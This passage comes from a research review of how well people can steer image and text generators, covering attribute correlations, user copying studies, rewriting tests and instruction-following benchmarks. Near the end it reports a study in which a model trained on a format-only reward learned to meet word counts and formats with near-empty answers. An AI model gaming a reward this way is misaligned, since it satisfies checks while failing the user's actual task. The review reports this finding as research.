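A simplified example shows why this matters for control. Suppose 45% of the people in the training pictures are tall with long feet, 45% are short with short feet, and each mismatched combination makes up 5%. A model with independent internal controls for height and foot length would produce all four combinations equally often, which matches the data poorly. A model with one control for overall size and another for whether the feet match the height can reproduce the percentages exactly. Training favors the second model, so a user who adjusts its size control changes height and foot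 length together.

Träuble and colleagues prove that when attributes are correlated in the data, a model with independent internal variables can match the data perfectly only if those variables mix the attributes. They also trained 4,260 models with methods designed to separate attributes. The methods failed to separate the correlated ones, but a few labeled examples were enough to correct a trained model. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that even without correlations, infinitely many models can produce the same data while mixing the attributes in different ways, so only built-in assumptions can favor a model that keeps them apart.

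These theorems concern a model's internal variables. A user who writes a prompt can name both attributes, and this may be enough. In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained diffusion models on colored handwritten digits and varied which digit-color combinations the training data contained. The table shows how often the pictures had the right digit and color, averaged over all combinations, including any missing from training.

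| Training data | Digit and color given together | Separate predictions for digit and color, combined |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations, equally common | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| All combinations, unequally common | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Only some of the combinations | 33.14% | 7.40% |

Unequal frequencies did no harm when the request named both attributes. This also limits the claim that common combinations override a prompt. The labels in this experiment were always correct, so a picture with the wrong color hardly fitted the request, and its higher prior made no difference. Web captions are much less reliable. The separate predictions did worse because each carried over the correlations in the data. Naming both attributes was not enough when combinations were missing from the data altogether.

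Similar links appear in larger systems. *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (2025) reports that attributes generally become more entangled from prompt to picture. *C$^3$TG* (2025) notes that adjusting a text's emotion, style, tone or topic can shift the others. According to *World Narrative Model for Highly Controllable Video Generation*, asking a video model to raise a character's arm often changes the background and lighting too.

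If correlations in the training data cause such side effects, the strongest should occur between the attributes that most often appear together in that data, and they should run in the same direction as in the data. Training on balanced examples should weaken them. This explanation is doubtful when raising an arm changes the lighting, since there is no obvious reason why raised arms and a particular kind of light would go together in videos.

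### Post-training rewards a substitute for the goal

Developers cannot score every output by whether it is what the user wanted, so reinforcement learning uses something measurable in its place, such as the predicted preference of a typical viewer. In a common version, training seeks high scores but penalizes the model for moving too far from where it started. The ideal result multiplies the starting probability of each output by

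e^(r/β)

where r is the score and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Suppose a striking picture with the wrong needle and a plain one with the right needle are equally likely at first, and the striking one scores one point higher. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds in its favor by about 7.4, so the correct picture falls from 50% to 12%. The scoring model may have no preference for wrong needles at all. It only has to care more about something else.

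What a model learns from rewards in one setting can also affect its outputs in others, because the same weights produce them all. Users can correct an unwanted habit, but probably not completely. In Castro and colleagues' formula, any shift in the AI's default μ changes the output by 1 − w times that shift, so a user who has moved the output nine tenths of the way toward what they want still gets a tenth of the shift.

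The problem can build up if developers train the next model on such outputs. Castro and colleagues show that the model's prior, meaning the range of preferences it treats as likely, then narrows, which makes unusual preferences harder to convey. If the variance of that prior halves, a message that used to move the output 90% of the way from the model's default to what the user wants moves it only 82%.

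Comparing the same model before and after post-training would test this explanation. If post-training causes the failure, the failure should appear or get worse afterward, and it should favor qualities that the reward signal scores highly. Changing the reward should also change the failure. If the model makes the same mistake before post-training, the mistake must have another cause. The comparison is difficult in practice because a model that has only been pretrained generally follows instructions badly.

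### The model lacks the ability

The rival account is that there is no control problem, and people overestimate what the model can do because its pictures look good. Wu and colleagues find that current image systems produce photorealistic pictures but have trouble with spatial puzzles, physical reasoning and changes that unfold over several steps. They argue that evaluations exaggerate progress by rewarding appearance over structure and causality. On this account, rendering brass and sunlight well is no evidence that a model can point a compass needle the right way, and an expert who admires the picture is judging the rendering.

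Two fairly easy tests can distinguish this account from the others: choosing the best of many attempts, and rewriting the prompt while leaving the generator unchanged.

| Cause of the failure | Best of many attempts | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information | Helps, but slowly if the target is very specific | Helps if it adds the missing details |
| Common combinations | Helps | Helps if it stresses the unusual part |
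| No usable direction | Helps only as often as luck allows | Helps only if other words do provide a direction |
| Linked attributes | Helps if the unusual combination ever occurs | Helps if it names every attribute that matters |
| Misdirected reward | Helps unless training has removed the variety | May help |
| Lack of ability | No better than luck | Does not help |

An odd picture that comes up in 9% of attempts has a 90% chance of appearing at least once in 24 attempts. If 100 attempts at a picture all fail, the chance of success per attempt is probably below about 3%.

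Luck can also make a model look more able than it is. If the test accepted an eighth of the circle, a generator that aimed the needle at random would be right about one time in eight, and at least one of 24 pictures would pass 96% of the time. Comparing the success rate of single attempts with the rate expected from guessing helps separate ability from luck. This is easier with prompts that have several independent requirements, because a random process would rarely satisfy them all.

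Best-of-many sampling raised the GenEval score of Gong and Gong's image model only from 0.88 to 0.89, with four times the computation. The same model reached 0.91 with 1.2 times the computation when the software checked the unfinished picture and redrew a faulty stage before continuing. This suggests that at least some of the failures were avoidable and not due to a lack of ability. Both methods relied on the model itself to find errors in its pictures, and a better checker might have found more.

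Rewriting prompts gives stronger evidence that the model has the ability. In *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026) had a language model expand prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Given only "a cherry tree in winter", the image model drew spring blossoms, but it correctly drew bare branches and snow when the rewritten prompt mentioned them. Rewriting raised the share of requirements met from 37.7% to 50.8% on prompts that require this kind of inference, and from 69.3% to 72.1% on prompts that only needed more detail.

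The image generator was the same throughout, so it could already draw what the rewritten prompts added. The language model supplied the inference from "winter" to "bare", which the generator had lacked. Abdulrahman and colleagues then trained only the text encoder to give plain prompts the effect of rewritten ones, and recovered 41% of the gain on the inference prompts. The problem for that 41% was the signal the generator received.

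A rewriting test needs a control, however, because any new wording is also another attempt. Vafa and colleagues found that rewriting people's first prompts without knowledge of the target image produced more than half the improvement that people got by revising the prompts themselves. Even with a control, the test can show only that an ability exists, not that it is missing. About half of the requirements in the inference prompts remained unmet after rewriting. The generator may be unable to meet them, or a better rewrite might work.

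## Experiments in which people steer a model toward a target

Vafa and colleagues measured the steerability gap on its own by asking people to recreate pictures that a model had already made. They gave ten image models captions drawn at random from the PixelProse dataset and used the resulting pictures as goals. Each participant saw a goal picture and had five attempts to make the same model reproduce it, seeing the result after each prompt. As in ordinary use, participants did not know the seed used to generate the picture.

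The models were DALL-E 2 and 3, four versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, two versions of Flux, Ideogram v2 Turbo and Photon Flash. In all, 277 people made 2,770 attempts to match 554 goal pictures, and other people gave 18,550 ratings of the results.

### How close people came

The raters imagined wanting the goal picture and receiving the attempt instead. They would have been dissatisfied 60% of the time, very dissatisfied 27% of the time, and very satisfied only 10% of the time. These figures cover all five attempts, including first tries, so people who kept their best picture probably did somewhat better.

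Practice helped little. Raters judged the fifth picture closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no progress. Photon Flash did best, with 74%. The results for Stable Diffusion 3 Large (51%) and Flux 1.1 Pro Ultra (54%) were within the margin of error of 50%.

Raters also judged whether each prompt better described the goal or the picture it had produced. For first prompts, they chose the goal 54% of the time. Vafa and colleagues treat this as a sign that the models don't draw what a reader of the prompt would expect. This is weak evidence, because raters would also split about evenly if both pictures fitted the prompt equally well. By the fifth prompt, the share had risen to 62%, and to 72% for DALL-E 2. These later prompts described the goal better than they described the resulting pictures, so missing information in the prompts can't fully explain the errors.

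Vafa and colleagues found only small differences between most of the models, but the newer models scored higher on DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. DALL-E 2, from 2022, scored 0.52, DALL-E 3 scored 0.62, and the eight models from 2024 scored between 0.65 and 0.70. Steering may therefore have improved, but the scores are not strictly comparable. Each model's targets were its own pictures, which are easier to match if they all look alike.

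### How much of the progress was luck

On DreamSim, a participant's best attempt scored on average 23% higher than the first. To find out how much of this came from learning, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first prompts from 100 of these sessions. Without seeing the goal or any of the pictures, it wrote four variations of each prompt that added detail. The best of the four achieved 52% of the improvement people had made with the same number of revisions. With 20 variations, the figure was 87%.

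Vafa and colleagues are not quite right to describe this as the improvement to expect from random chance. The instructions asked for more detail, and detail may help by itself. DreamSim also compared all the rewriter's pictures with the goal and kept the closest, a choice that a real user can make by looking. The result therefore suggests that much of what people gain by revising a prompt comes from making several different pictures and keeping the best one, and less from understanding the model better.

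The seed accounts for some of the remaining distance. Stable Diffusion accepts more than four billion seeds, so a person with five guesses has about a one in a billion chance of hitting the right one. This is why letting participants choose their own seeds made almost no difference. The average similarity was 0.674 with the choice and 0.672 without it. In the test with a limited number of seeds, the strictest limit was a single seed. Every attempt then started from the same noise as the goal, which helps to explain why the copies came closer. The researchers' evidence that the limits made the model worse at matching other models' pictures is rough, because it rests on at most 30 combinations of prompt and seed for each of 50 pictures.

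### Headlines

The same design works for text. Vafa and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrite news headlines in a particular style. Participants saw the original and the rewritten headline and had five attempts to get the model to produce the rewritten one. An extra rule barred them from using words that appeared only in the rewritten headline, so they could not simply dictate the answer. The experiment had 62 participants, 118 goal headlines and 2,030 ratings.

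Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and the last headline improved on the first only 47% of the time. One participant had to turn a headline about the son of the actor James Gandolfini into "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant first asked for the tone of a skeptical scientific article, and the result already included "artistic evolution" and "a critical examination". But the participant misunderstood the target, apparently not recognizing *The Sopranos* as a television series, and next asked the model to highlight the artist's high-pitched voice. The model followed this instruction and produced headlines about high notes, and the fifth headline was further from the target than the first.

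The ban on words also makes the task unlike ordinary writing, where someone who wants "progeny" in a headline can normally type it. The study tests whether people can describe a style well enough for a model to find the same words, and a skilled human editor might also fail to find them from such a description.

### Choosing pictures instead of rewriting prompts

Vafa and colleagues then tried a method that requires no further writing. The person types one prompt and gets a picture. In each of four rounds, the software offers two variations, and the person picks one or keeps the current picture. The software makes a variation by mixing the current starting noise z with fresh noise ε:

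new noise = [(1 − s) · z + s · ε] / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

The number s sets the size of the change, and the division keeps the strength of the noise constant. At s = 0.1 the new noise has a correlation of 0.99 with the old, at s = 0.5 the correlation is 0.71, and at s = 1 none of the old noise remains. The simple version makes random variations, while the other uses reinforcement learning to choose the size of the change for each round. Training used 60,000 simulated sessions in which a program played the user and always picked the picture closest to the goal. *The Steerability of Generative Models* (Bentley, 2025), a thesis from the same project, calls this approach Reinforcement Learning for Human Steering.

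In a test with 500 people, the goals came from either ordinary captions or prompts for abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe. The table shows how often the last picture was closer to the goal than the first was, with the average gain in DreamSim score in brackets.

| Method | Ordinary captions | Tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% (0.025) | 56.2% (0.029) |
| Choosing among random variations | 62.0% (0.040) | 66.8% (0.053) |
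| Choosing among variations sized by reinforcement learning | 74.2% (0.053) | 70.7% (0.072) |

Vafa and colleagues describe the result as a more than twofold improvement, referring to the average gain. The standard errors are about three to five percentage points, so the full method is clearly better than rewriting, but it is less clear how much the reinforcement learning adds to the simple version.

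The comparison also favors choosing, because a person who chooses can keep a good picture. A person who rewrites the prompt gets a new picture each time, and the last may be worse than an earlier one. Comparing each person's best picture would be fairer. The study also used DreamSim both to train the method and to score it. It tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022, because the method needs access to the starting noise, which commercial services usually don't provide.

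Even so, the method changes only the noise and keeps the prompt fixed. Its success suggests that much of the remaining difference between the output and the target is in layout and other details that the noise affects, and that people recognize these details more easily than they can describe them.

### Does copying resemble ordinary use?

Few people need an exact copy of a picture they can already see. The copying task is harder than most everyday goals, since a user who wants a lighthouse at dusk would usually accept thousands of different pictures. But it is easier in that the participant knows exactly what the target looks like.

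In *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025) asked 50 professional artists and 49 laypeople to copy pictures made with SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, using the same model with different seeds. Participants had two minutes, up to 30 words and one attempt for each picture. The researchers scored the copies with CLIP, on a scale where 1 means identical. Four pictures made from the same prompt with different seeds had an average similarity of 0.93 to one another, while a typical artist's copy had an estimated similarity of about 0.90 to its target. On this measure, artists came nearly as close as they probably would have with the original prompt. CLIP captures subject and style better than exact placement, so this result is compatible with the raters' dissatisfaction, but it suggests that a good part of that dissatisfaction may concern details that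 no ordinary wording would have fixed.

The artists had worked in visual art for 22 years on average, yet they scored only 0.03 higher than the laypeople. Prior experience with AI made no reliable difference. Given the target pictures and the same word limit, GPT-4o wrote prompts that worked as well as the artists' and better than the laypeople's. Skill at describing pictures therefore helps somewhat, but professional training does not remove the difficulty of steering a model toward a target.

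People working toward their own goals have different problems. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* describes a study in which 128 people designed things such as a logo, a poster or a dream bedroom with FLUX.1. Half of them wrote and revised prompts. The other half answered questions by clicking on example pictures, and a language model turned the answers into a prompt. Both groups then rated how well the results matched their intentions, out of 28.

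| | Writing prompts | Answering visual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Match with intention | 18.2 | 21.8 |
| Pictures generated before a satisfactory one | 8.1 | 4.9 |

The average for writing prompts is equivalent to about 4.6 on a seven-point scale, which is mildly positive and less discouraging than the copying results. Some participants still had the familiar complaint that the system made the right kind of image but they could not make the final adjustments. One was "only about 65 percent satisfied" for this reason. The people who answered questions generated fewer pictures, but they answered between ten and eleven questions each and reported about the same workload, so they did not necessarily do less work.

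These ratings may partly reflect goals that changed. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* describes one participant who began with 21 words about a large bedroom with a fireplace and finished with a 160-word prompt that included pop art and lighting under the furniture. The participant had apparently not planned these details and chose them after seeing examples. A system that offers attractive options can raise satisfaction without bringing users closer to what they first had in mind. This is probably fine for someone designing a bedroom, but it would be a problem for an architect who has to meet a client's specification.

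Goals can also become stricter as the pictures improve. In *POET* (2025), a study of a tool that varies image prompts automatically, many participants began by exploring and then developed specific requirements. When the model met their expectations, they immediately thought of further criteria, and eventually they asked for things it did not produce. A better model might therefore lead users to set more ambitious goals and leave them about as frustrated as before.

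Even a goal that many different pictures would satisfy can be hard to reach. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) describes a study in which 20 people tried to produce sets of varied pictures. Some wanted a diverse set of doctors, with one doctor in each picture, but the model kept drawing crowds of them. One participant said, "I don't know why it keeps giving me so many". The model could presumably draw a single doctor, though the study did not check, so this looks like a failure of steering.

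### How people adapt to a better model

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) ran a larger copying experiment with 1,893 people. Each participant used either DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3, without knowing which, and wrote at least ten prompts. Participants earned $4, and the best fifth earned another $8. The 15 target pictures came from stock-photo sites and similar sources, so the models may have been unable to produce some of them. The results therefore mix the producibility gap with the steerability gap.

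People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target by 0.0164 on the CLIP scale. This is a small difference, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer and more often built on their earlier ones. To separate the model's contribution from theirs, the researchers ran the prompts again on both models:

| | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users' prompts, moved from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
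| DALL-E 3 users' prompts instead of DALL-E 2 users' prompts, both on DALL-E 3 | 0.0079 |

About half of the benefit of the better model therefore came from people adapting their prompts to it. This split is imprecise, because the p-value for the second figure (0.024) implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015. The longer prompts did not detectably help on DALL-E 2, which suggests that the older model could not use the extra description. The upgrade helped weaker performers more than stronger ones, but the benefit of adapting the prompts did not vary detectably with skill.

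The mathematical model that Jahani and colleagues use to motivate the experiment supports this pattern only in part. They write quality as 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capacity, s the user's skill and x the user's effort, and each unit of effort costs k. The best amount of effort is then

x\* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

They claim that the best level of effort, x\*, rises with θ because a better model makes trying harder more worthwhile. But this holds only when effort is so burdensome that θs is less than about 2.7 times k. If s = 1 and k = 0.05, raising θ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers x\* from 4.6 to 3.5, because a better model requires less help. The longer prompts were observed in an experiment, so that finding doesn't depend on this formula.

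A third group used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 rewrites each prompt before it reaches the image model. The participants did not know their prompts were being rewritten. Their advantage over the DALL-E 2 group was 58% smaller than that of people whose prompts reached the model mostly unchanged. The researchers found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or subtly changed a prompt's meaning.

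This result differs from the blind rewriter's improvement on people's first prompts largely because the two studies scored rewrites differently. Vafa and colleagues kept the best of several rewrites and counted a result worse than the original as zero improvement, so a rewriter could do well by producing variety. Jahani and colleagues averaged over all the prompts, so bad rewrites counted in full. Hidden rewriting also makes it harder for users to learn from mistakes, because they don't know which words produced the picture.

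### Non-experts writing instructions for text and code

Studies with language models also usually fail to separate what the model can do from how well people can steer it. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied people without AI expertise designing prompts for chatbots. According to Vafa and colleagues, these people struggled to make systematic progress. That resembles the headline experiment, where the fifth attempt was no better than the first. But the chatbot study did not establish that the model could do what its users wanted, so the limits of a model from 2023 or earlier may have caused part of their trouble.

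Programming makes success easier to judge, because the code either works or doesn't. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, observed 120 beginners at three academic institutions. Beginners can have trouble describing what the program should do, recognizing whether the generated code is correct, and revising the prompt when it isn't. Recognizing errors is rarely a problem when people copy a picture, because anyone can see when the picture is wrong. A beginner who can't read the code may accept a faulty program or change a prompt that was working.

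In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues tested two possible reasons for the beginners' failures. Students might lack the technical vocabulary for a good prompt, or they might not realize how much information the model needs. The researchers changed the technical terms in prompts to measure the effect of vocabulary, and they also analyzed the prompts' content. They conclude that content matters more. For these users, missing information is a major cause of failure, and advice about phrasing would help little.

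### Newer models and editing by conversation

In all the experiments where the model is known, the image generator dates from 2022 to 2024. Current generators follow long prompts better, so the 60% dissatisfaction rate should not be applied to them. Many also let users ask for changes to an existing picture, whereas each prompt in the copying studies started a new one. This ought to help, as choosing among variations did, because users can keep what is already right.

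Automated tests suggest that this advantage is incomplete. In *EdiVal-Agent* (2025), software gave image-editing models three successive instructions. Scores for visual consistency fell at every turn for GPT-Image-1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Image-Edit. *EditThinker* (2025) uses a second model to inspect each edited picture and rewrite the instruction. This improved many edits, but in one example, refining a picture of a dog on a beach further introduced unwanted changes and lowered its score from 4.0 to 3.33. Attempts to correct a facial expression and a piece of Chinese text still failed after 16 rounds. A person might have stopped sooner, gone back to an earlier version or described the problem differently, so these tests can't replace a study of people using the same models.

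## Automated tests of text models

A study with people can cover a few hundred goals. If a program writes the requests and scores the results, researchers can test every model on the same thousands of goals, but only for attributes that a program can measure. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test for rewriting, where a user wants a text to be, for example, more formal or easier to read.

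### Requests as movements in a space of attributes

Chang and colleagues describe a text with four numbers. Reading difficulty is an estimate of the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise the formality score, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it. The other two numbers measure the variety of the vocabulary and the length in words. The researchers rescaled all four so that the range from 0 to 1 covers the middle 95% of their texts. For length, that range is 78 to 1,509 words.

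Every text is then a point in a four-dimensional space. The user wants to move from the source text z₀ to a goal z\*, but the model's output lands at ẑ. The steering error is the straight-line distance between ẑ and z\*. It has two components:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction ÷ length of the requested move

side-effect share = error at right angles to that direction ÷ length of the actual move

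In an example that scores only reading difficulty and formality, the source text is at (0.5, 0.5). The user wants a harder text that is equally formal, at (0.8, 0.5), and the model returns one at (0.7, 0.8). The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32. Reading difficulty is 0.1 short of a requested change of 0.3, so the miscalibration is 0.33. The text moved by √(0.2² + 0.3²), or 0.36, and the part of that movement at right angles to the request was 0.3, so the side-effect share is 0.83. A test of reading difficulty alone would show that the model made two thirds of the requested change, but would not detect the larger change in formality.

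The side-effect share is the sine of the angle between the requested move and the actual one. Here the angle is 56 degrees. If a request names several attributes, the share also counts changes to them that are out of proportion to the request. For example, a user might want difficulty and formality to rise by 0.3 each, but the model raises only formality, by 0.6. The side-effect share is then 0.71, although the model changed nothing that the user wanted to keep.

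### Results for 2,048 rewriting goals

The main test paired each of 64 source texts with 32 goals. The texts came from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and summaries of television episodes. Each goal required changing three of the four attributes by between 0.1 and 0.7 and keeping the fourth constant. A program turned the goal into an instruction, adding "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. The standard prompt also included an instruction to change nothing else, even if the result sounded awkward. Before scoring, the software sorted the requested and actual changes into the same size categories, so a model did not have to match the exact number behind a word like "slightly".

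Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had a median steering error of 0.452, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did slightly better with 0.429. Choosing the attribute levels at random would give 0.770. Larger models were better calibrated. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

Side effects were barely smaller in larger models. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median share, 0.718, or an angle of about 46 degrees. A move in a random direction in four dimensions would typically score about 0.91, so the model followed requests, but only loosely. Because every request named three attributes, some of the 0.718 must come from the model making some requested changes more fully than others.

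Requests that mentioned reading difficulty but not formality provide more direct evidence of side effects. In response to these requests, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make texts more formal when it made them harder to read. Its error was also higher for requests that moved the two attributes in opposite directions, such as harder but less formal, than for requests that moved them in the same direction (0.535 compared with 0.404). GPT-4.1 and the largest DeepSeek and Qwen models in the test showed the same pattern.

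This would be expected if attributes that occur together in the training data change together. However, when Chang and colleagues calculated which attributes moved together in Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites, after allowing for the source text and the request, many of the links ran in the opposite direction to those in the source texts. The source texts are only a rough guide to the training data, but some of the links seem to come from the model itself.

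The researchers selected the source texts so that unusual combinations of attributes counted as much as common ones. This weighting does not explain the poor results, because the scores were similar, and slightly worse, without it.

### Prompt wording, repeated attempts and training

Chang and colleagues tried several remedies on Llama 3.1 8B. Calibration improved with more detailed prompts, some of which gave specific advice such as combining short sentences. The best prompt lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe with every prompt.

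It worked better to have the model write several versions and let software keep the one closest to the goal. With four versions, the small model's median error was 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's error with one. The model could therefore produce better rewrites than it usually did, so part of its error was a steerability gap. The method takes a lot of computation, since each doubling of the number of versions lowered the median error by at most 0.031. It also needs a program that has been given the exact goal. A user who wants a text to be "slightly less formal" would have to read all the versions.

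The last remedy was reinforcement learning with the steering error as a penalty. To keep the problem simple, the researchers used only reading difficulty and formality, and asked for a change in one of them at a time. The table gives averages over 1,024 new requests.

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
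| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training, one attempt | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

One attempt from the trained model came closer to the goal than the best of 128 from the untrained model, but side effects did not decrease. They were already low, partly because the untrained model changed so little. It returned the source text word for word in 13% of cases, and training ended this copying. Training that penalized only side effects reduced their share to 0.025 but raised miscalibration to 1.463, which is worse than the score of 1 for leaving the text unchanged.

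Chang and colleagues also conclude that training made the two attributes more independent, because requests for opposite changes no longer caused more side effects than requests for matching ones. This conclusion is too generous, because the difference disappeared mainly through a rise in the side-effect share for matching changes, from 0.216 to 0.322. The share for opposite changes barely fell, from 0.330 to 0.317.

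Some of the measured side effects may come from the formulas used to measure them. When asked to make a news story less formal, the trained model replaced "thrust into the limelight" with "totally getting roasted" and added so many filler words that the average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words. The measured reading level therefore rose from grade 9.9 to 12.6, though few readers would find the new version that much harder. A language model that compared pairs of texts on the same four attributes agreed with the formulas between 67% and 84% of the time.

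### Average and worst-case success

IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a standard test of instruction-following. Its 541 prompts set requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a particular format. Leading models now score close to the maximum, and GPT-5 reached 95.9%. These scores are averages, however, and a user may care more about whether a model will follow a particular instruction every time. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also uses IFEval to look for damage from editing a model's internal activations.

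Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, introduced a stricter version of the test, IFEval++, which adds nine close variants to each prompt. Three rephrase it, three add a harmless extra requirement, and three change a detail such as the number of words or the task. A model gets credit only if it passes all ten. On this measure GPT-5 scored 78.4%, which is 18.3% below its original score. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%.

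In a preliminary experiment, Dong and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-8B writing tasks with limits from 50 to 800 words in steps of 10. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many of the responses fail. Any text of at most 600 words also meets the looser limit, so the model was evidently able to produce an acceptable answer but did not.

Some loss is unavoidable when a model has to pass all ten variants of a prompt. If GPT-5 passed each variant 95.9% of the time and its failures were scattered at random, it would pass all ten only 0.959¹⁰ = 66% of the time. It actually passes all ten 78.4% of the time, so its failures cluster in certain groups of prompts. The 18.3% loss therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 is unusually sensitive to wording, but it does mean that the average pass rate overstates how well the model works for someone who needs every version to pass.

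A language model wrote the variants, so a few may be faulty. Such faults are unlikely to explain much of the loss, because the program that screened the variants caught 2,997 of 3,000 prompts with deliberate errors. The two measures can also rank models differently. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the 26 open models on IFEval but seventh on the strict version.

Dong and colleagues tried three ways to improve reliability:

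- **Predicting failures.** If software could tell in advance that a model would fail on a prompt, it could choose another wording. The models' own statements of confidence were little better than chance. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state at the end of the prompt did better, ranking a successful prompt above an unsuccessful one about 76% of the time, but this is still too unreliable for most uses.
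- **Fine-tuning.** Training Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions slightly lowered its strict score. Training on prompts similar to the test, paired with responses from a stronger model, raised it above 45%. The researchers made these training prompts from the same IFEval prompts as the test and removed only exact duplicates, so the gain may not carry over to other instructions.
- **Using more computation.** Longer reasoning usually helped, especially GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B worse. Sampling several responses and keeping one that passed was the most effective method. With three samples per prompt, the small Qwen3-4B did better than Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model in the main test, did with one.

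The success of repeated sampling again suggests that the models had the ability but used it unreliably. Repeated sampling helps in practice only if a person or program can identify the good response. A program can easily check a word limit, but no comparable program exists for checking whether a condolence letter has the right tone.

### Many instructions in one document

Most IFEval prompts contain only one to three requirements. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 784 longer tasks with up to 80 requirements each. Most of the tasks give the model an outline and attach each requirement to one section, for example that the history section be in German and use a certain word at least three times. The other tasks have no outline, and their requirements apply to the whole text. A program checks some requirements, and a language model judges the rest, including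 whether the text covers the requested content.

GPT-5.5 met nearly all requirements that applied to individual sections, with an average score of 0.96. It scored 0.71 when the requirements applied to the whole text, even though there were far fewer of them. The best model on the whole-text tasks, the open-weight Kimi K3, averaged 0.84.

This result is hard to interpret because GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, also averaged 0.71 on the whole-text tasks, although it averaged only 0.59 on the others. The whole-text score therefore probably depends on something besides skill at following instructions. Some requirements may have conflicted, since the software that assembled the tasks did not check for this. The judge is an unlikely cause because it was more lenient with whole documents, which should have raised the whole-text scores. It was also too lenient overall, accepting 45 of 78 passages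 that people had rejected, so 0.96 may be too high.

Even a model that averages 0.96 can often miss at least one requirement when there are many. If a document has 20 requirements and the model has a 96% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it meets all of them only 44% of the time.

The number of instructions alone had little effect on the strongest models' scores. Goldstein and colleagues measured how a section's score changed as they added requirements to other sections. Over four levels from "few" to "numerous", the score fell by 5.5% per step for GPT-5 nano, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3.

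The same researchers found that a model can learn to satisfy checkable instructions without doing the task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with an existing reward that checks only requirements such as word counts and formats. Its IFEval score rose from 71.2% to 76.4%, but its typical answer to a set of other prompts shrank from 114 words to 18. Many of these answers met the formal requirement and said almost nothing. A reward that also covered content avoided this problem. It raised the LIFT score from 0.42 to 0.82 but improved results on two independent tests by less than one percentage point. A higher IFEval score is therefore weak evidence of better control unless someone also checks the answers.

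### Consistency in the newest models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these tests and covers models from late 2026. It has 544 questions that people find easy, 228 of them without images. The questions form 136 families of four similar versions, and each model answered every version six times.

To measure consistency, the researchers calculate how often four answers drawn from the six would all be correct. If a model gets five of six right, its single-try score is 83%, but only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the wrong answer, so its consistency score is 33%. A family's score is the product of its four versions' scores, so a single mistake in 24 answers reduces it from 100% to 33%.

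The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on this demanding measure for the text-only families. With the image questions included, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try and 92.4% consistently. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% and 73.7%. Refusals and answers that hit the length limit accounted for about three points of its consistency shortfall.

When GPT-6.2 Astra got a question wrong, it almost always failed again on repeated tries. Four tries instead of one raised its success rate only from 97.8% to 97.9%. But it solved at least one version in every family, so rewording a failed question slightly would often work better than repeating it. Weaker models were less consistent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's success rate rose from 68.7% with one try to 83.6% with four.

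Different models also tended to fail on the same version of a question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 main models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. Kelly and colleagues checked that the versions followed the same logic, but they had people answer only the original question in each family, so some variants may be harder. People averaged 90.8% on the originals. If they did equally well on the variants and erred independently, they would get all four versions right on a single try 68% of the time.

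In 8% of the wrong answers, the model either solved the familiar version of a puzzle, ignoring a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. This resembles image models' tendency to produce common combinations, although here the prompt stated the unusual part explicitly.

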